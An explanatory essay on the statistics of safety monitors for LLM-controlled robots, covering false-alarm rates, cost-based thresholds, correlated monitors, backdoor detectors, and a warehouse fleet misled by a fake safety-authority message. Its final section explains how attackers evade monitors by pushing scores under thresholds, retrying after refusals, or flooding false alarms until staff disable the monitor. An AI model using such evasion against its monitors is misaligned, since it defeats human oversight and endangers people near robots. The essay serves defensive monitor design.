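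Suppose a robot receives 10,000 instructions, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor flags 80% of the dangerous instructions and 12% of the safe ones. These rates are close to those of PRISM, the activation probe that Wang and colleagues tested on physical dangers.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe | 1,199 | 8,791 | 9,990 |

Only 8 of the 1,207 alarms are real, or 0.66%. In general, if π is the share of instructions that are dangerous (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

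P(danger | alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Half of the tasks in PRISM's main benchmark were dangerous. With π = 0.5, the same formula gives a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 87%, although the monitor is no better. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on a robot that rarely receives a dangerous instruction.

An alarm still raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 0.66%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.02%. But a person who has to investigate 150 alarms to find one real danger will probably start dismissing them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 12% to about 0.08% without the detector missing more real dangers.

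### False alarms add up over a task

The calculation above assumes one check per instruction, but many monitors check every step. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

To keep the chance for the whole task at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.05%.

False alarms at different steps of a task are rarely independent. An unusual lamp in the corner may set off the monitor at every step of one task and at no step of the next. The false alarms then cluster in a few tasks, so fewer tasks are interrupted than the 63% expected if steps were independent. Engineers can't work out the share of tasks interrupted from the rate per step, so they need to count the tasks with at least one alarm.

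*TMT* measures false alarms for its backdoor detectors as the share of benign rollouts flagged. In the GoBA test, Deep SVDD, an older anomaly detector, flagged 43% of benign rollouts on new tasks. Even a rate of 5% per task would be noticeable in daily use, since a robot that does 30 tasks a day would average one or two false alarms.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a missed danger, and p the probability that the current case is dangerous. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_false, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Staying silent has an expected cost of pC_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when pC_miss > (1 − p)C_false, which rearranges to

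p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The table applies this rule to two robots, using the monitor and the 10,000 instructions from the first example. The dollar amounts are made up. After a false alarm, the warehouse robot waits in an aisle until a worker looks at its camera image. The care robot helps people out of bed and brings them medicine, so an unnecessary stop can leave someone half standing or delay a dose.

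| | Warehouse robot stops | Care robot stops at once | Care robot slows down and asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $2 | $100 | $5 |
| Cost of a missed danger | $2,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Threshold for p | 0.10% | 0.99% | 0.05% |
| Total cost without the monitor | $20,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost with the monitor | $6,400 | $139,900 | $26,000 |

After an alarm, p is 0.66%, which is above the warehouse robot's threshold, so that robot should stop. A care robot that can only stop at once would do better to ignore this monitor, because p is below its threshold in the second column, even though missing a danger is five times as bad for it as for the warehouse robot. If the care robot could slow down and ask instead, it should respond to the alarm, provided that this prevents as much harm as stopping would.

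For this monitor, an alarm is worth acting on only if a missed danger is more than about 150 times as harmful as a false alarm. If it is more than about 4,400 times as harmful, a person should approve every instruction, because even those that pass the monitor are too risky.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a gentler response. A household robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its gripper. Instead, the robot could slow down, keep 1 m away from the child rather than the usual 0.3 m, and put the pan somewhere further away. Responding this way could make a false alarm less disruptive without ignoring the danger.

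The rule also assumes that a correct alarm prevents all of the harm. If harm worth C_hit still occurs after a correct alarm, the threshold becomes

C_false / (C_false + C_miss − C_hit).

If the care robot has already lifted someone, and stopping would still cause $6,000 of harm when the danger is real, the threshold rises from 0.99% to 2.4%. The robot therefore needs different thresholds for lifting a person and for carrying laundry.

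### A score is not a probability of danger

A probe may output 0.9, but that is not necessarily the p in the formula. If half of its training examples were dangerous, the output reflects that share. Engineers can correct for this with odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

true odds = probe's odds × π / (1 − π).

An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With a base rate of 0.1%, the corrected odds are about 0.009 to 1, so p is about 0.9%. That would be high enough to justify stopping the warehouse robot but slightly too low to justify stopping the care robot at once. The correction works only if the probe's outputs were accurate probabilities on the balanced data and someone can estimate the base rate.

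Monitors trained only on normal examples have a further problem. Their detection rate is unknown, so engineers can't calculate p.

*TMT*'s tests on a physical arm show how badly a threshold can perform when it is set without attack data. The four detectors below all had a perfect AUC, so each had some threshold that would have caught every attack without a false alarm. *TMT* set the thresholds using benign rollouts of other tasks, and only one of the four achieved that result.

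| Detector | AUC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| ReDiffuser | 1.00 | 100% | 17% |
| DUP-MS | 1.00 | 100% | 67% |
| LogpZO | 1.00 | 67% | 0% |

When its benign rollouts covered all the tasks in the simulator, a detector called STRIP had an AUC of 0.95 against the GoBA backdoor and detected 80% of the attacks. On new tasks its AUC was still 0.94, but it detected only 4%. Its scores still separated attacks from benign rollouts almost as well, but the threshold was wrong for the scores on the new tasks.

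### What a small test can prove

All these calculations need error rates, which engineers have to estimate from tests. Small tests can produce perfect results by luck. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is f, it has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of raising no false alarm in n independent safe tasks. The highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the f for which this chance is 5%:

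f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten tasks, f is 26%. A monitor that wrongly stops one safe task in four would get through a ten-task test with no false alarms about once in 18 attempts. The same formula works for attacks when none succeed. The table applies it to some of the perfect results from earlier sections.

| Result | Number of trials | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard blocked no safe tasks on the physical robot | 10 | 26% |
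| RoboGuard let through no attacks on the physical robot | 35 | 8% |
| RuleGraph failed none of the harmless requests | 40 | 7% |
| RuleGraph let through none of the longer harmful requests | 97 | 3% |
| TrustVLA raised no false alarms in the BadVLA test | 2,000 | 0.15% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest tests. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without an error. At a rate of 0.08%, half of the alarms in the first example would be real, and showing that the rate is below that level takes about 3,700 trials without an error.

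The formula assumes independent trials, which rephrased prompts are not. RoboGuard's 35 attacks were five versions each of seven harmful behaviours. If RoboGuard has a good rule against blocking exits, it will probably stop all five versions of that request, so the last four add little evidence. A standard correction replaces n with an effective number of trials,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 35 attacks count as about 12, and the limit rises from 8% to 23%. If all the versions always succeed or fail together, the attacks count as seven, and the limit is 35%.

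The true value is probably in between, because rewording a command can change what a robot does, as Huang and colleagues report. A test in which nothing fails cannot be used to estimate ρ. Testing more kinds of harm would help more than testing more versions of the same seven.

These limits also apply only to cases like those in the test. Testing a detector on ten easy errands provides no evidence about how it would handle a request to help someone out of a chair.

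### Combining two monitors

Adding a second monitor can either catch more dangers or reduce false alarms, depending on how the robot combines their alarms. Suppose two monitors each detect 80% of dangers and flag 5% of safe cases, and their errors are independent. If an alarm from either one counts, the robot misses only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangers, but the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If both have to agree, the false-positive rate falls to 0.05² = 0.25%, but the detection rate also falls, to 0.8² = 64%.

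The table shows what this means for the 10,000 instructions.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80% | 5% | 8 | 500 |
| Alarm from either | 96% | 9.75% | 9.6 | 974 |
| Alarm from both | 64% | 0.25% | 6.4 | 25 |

Accepting an alarm from either monitor, instead of using just one, catches 1.6 more dangers but raises about 475 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed danger is more than about 300 times as harmful as a false alarm. Below that ratio, it is better to require alarms from both monitors.

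The warehouse robot, with a ratio of 1,000, should therefore stop when either monitor raises an alarm. The care robot that can only stop at once has a ratio of 100 and should stop only when both do. Its total cost would then fall to about $38,500, compared with $100,000 without a monitor. Requiring both alarms also saves computing time, because a slow second monitor needs to run only after the first raises an alarm.

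### Why monitors miss the same dangers

The benefit shrinks if the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes. If m is each monitor's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a danger is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 12% instead of 4%. False alarms follow the same formula.

| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
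| Alarm from either: detection rate | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| Alarm from either: false-positive rate | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% |
| Alarm from both: detection rate | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Alarm from both: false-positive rate | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |

If the two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, requiring both to agree gives ten times as many false alarms as it would if their errors were independent. If the monitors always make the same errors, there is no benefit to using the second one.

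A robot's monitors are likely to make correlated errors. They may use the same base model, as when one LLM both writes the safety rules and judges the plan. Even monitors that use different models can share blind spots, as can a planner and its judge. Kim and colleagues point out that Qwen, Llama, Gemini and GPT models may share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so buying the monitor from another company doesn't guarantee independence. They call for ways to measure how strongly a monitor's failures depend on those of the model it supervises.

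The monitors may also rely on the same world model. If the mapping software has not recorded a person in the corridor, a rule checker and an LLM judge will both approve a plan to drive through it, even if they share nothing else.

Kim and colleagues recommend that a monitor share no parameters or training objectives with the robot's own model, and that it check explicit outputs such as plans and motor commands instead of the model's internal representations. An activation probe such as PRISM doesn't meet that standard, because it depends entirely on what the planner represents. But a planner can represent a danger and still write a dangerous plan, and in that case the probe would not share the planner's error. Independence from the planner is useful, but engineers also need to know which failures each monitor would catch.

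### Evidence for checks at several stages

In their *Science Robotics* paper, Robey and colleagues call for several layers of protection. Penn Engineering describes three: explicit rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that teach the model which actions are safe. The checks are meant to reduce the chance that one failure compromises the whole robot. Hassani, a co-author, says that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which tests written rules for robot behaviour, also calls for redundant and independent modules to double-check a robot's actions.

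The argument is strongest when the stages use different evidence. The arm's force sensors may still reveal a jailbreak that fooled the check on the prompt, and the wording of the request may still reveal an attack whose movements look harmless. But several strict checks in a row behave like the "alarm from either" rule, so their false alarms add up. Kim and colleagues warn that a robot with such checks may reject good plans and stop unnecessarily. They suggest that a check on the plan should approve it on condition that the motion controller can keep a safe distance, and reject it only if the controller reports that it can't. They argue for this design but don't test it.

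*TMT* is one of the few studies that measure two signals both separately and together. Its signals are an input score and a layer score, and the table gives the results for the DropVLA backdoor.

| Signal | Detection rate, familiar tasks | Average delay, familiar tasks | Detection rate, new tasks | Average delay, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input score | 100% | 9.5 queries | 15.2% | 15.5 queries |
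| Layer score | 72% | 3.7 queries | 73.6% | 6.3 queries |
| Either | 100% | 2.4 queries | 73.6% | 5.7 queries |

The combination of the two scores detected 73.6% of the attacks on new tasks, exactly as many as the layer score alone, so the input score caught no attack that the layer score had missed. If the two scores had been independent, the combination should have detected about 78%. They may overlap because they come from the same network.

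The combination still cut the average delay on familiar tasks to about a quarter of the input score's, without raising more false alarms than that score did alone. On new tasks, the layer score compensated for nearly all of the input score's decline in performance. A second signal can therefore be useful if it is faster or handles change better, even if it doesn't raise the detection rate in a particular test. However, the test covers only two scores inside one detector, so it doesn't show how a prompt filter, a rule checker and a motion monitor would perform together.

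### False claims in a fleet of robots

When robots share a map and a planner, one error can affect all of them. In *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, Khalid and Min (2026) simulated a warehouse where 3 to 12 robots collect and deliver goods. An LLM operator receives a message, apparently from a safety authority, that falsely reports obstacles. The study assumes that the operator believes the message, so it measures the consequences of the deception but not how often it works.

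One robot's detour can force others to reroute, even though the robots don't persuade one another of the false claim. Because the planner reserves a path for each robot in turn, a detour may take up space that another robot needed. The second robot then has to change course even if its own path never came near the supposed obstacle. When the false obstacles sealed off delivery points, robots that accepted the claim could not finish their work.

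Checking the claim is the obvious remedy, but careless checking made matters worse. Khalid and Min compared each method's extra travel, E, with the extra travel E₀ that resulted from simply believing the claim:

containment = 1 − E / E₀.

A score of 1 means no extra travel, 0 means as much extra travel as believing the false claim would cause, and a negative score means more than that. One method sent just enough robots to inspect every reported obstacle and halted the others. Another sent every robot. A third let robots carry on if their paths were clear, but never revised its decisions. All reported scores for these three methods were negative. With 12 robots and a mixture of relevant and irrelevant obstacles, the first method scored −3.87, which means it caused almost five times as much extra travel as believing the false claim.

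Khalid and Min's own method, Verify–Adapt–Hold, gives priority to obstacles that affect a robot's route. A robot keeps to its original path if an inspector can check the obstacle before the robot gets there, and otherwise takes a temporary detour. The planner shortens the detours as soon as any robot sees that the floor is clear. The method scored between 0.60 and 1.00 in all but one of the reported conditions. It scored −0.65 with a fleet of three robots whose paths were all blocked, because the fleet was too small to spare an inspector.

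The score somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it counts travel only until the last delivery, and Verify–Adapt–Hold postpones some inspections until after that. Every reported obstacle was also false. In a real warehouse some reported obstacles would exist, and the method would need to be shown to keep robots away from them. The LLM that assigns the inspections never receives the deceptive message, which protects it from the wording, but it is the same model as the deceived operator (gpt-oss-120b).

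The C_false used to set a monitor's threshold depends on the fleet. A false alarm that delays one robot by a minute may delay 12 robots by much more if they share a planner, and the delay depends heavily on how the fleet investigates the alarm.

### An attacker who adapts

When engineers set a threshold on normal examples, the detection rate depends on the scores of the attacks, and the attacker has some control over those. They can look for an instruction x that still causes harm but satisfies

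s(x) ≤ τ,

where s is the anomaly score and τ is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the attacks in a benchmark all score between 7 and 9. The monitor has a detection rate of 100% until someone rewrites one of those attacks so that it scores 4.8. The false-positive guarantee still holds, and it gives no warning that anything has changed.

An attacker may not need to know the monitor's score, because they can usually tell whether the robot obeyed and try again if it didn't. If a monitor misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed sooner. Some monitors hold up well, as RoboGuard did against attackers who could see its decisions and rules, but only testing a monitor against an attacker who adapts can show whether it does.

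Limiting the number of attempts would help, but it requires a low false-positive rate. Suppose a robot locks out anyone who sets off three alarms in ten instructions. If the monitor has a 12% chance of flagging each safe instruction, independently of the others, a user who gives ten safe instructions has about an 11% chance of being locked out. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that chance falls to about 0.01%.

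An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. The message in Khalid and Min's warehouse harmed nobody directly, but it made empty floor look dangerous, and the robots wasted time avoiding it. An attacker who repeats this often enough may persuade the staff to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, and could then send the command they wanted the robot to obey.
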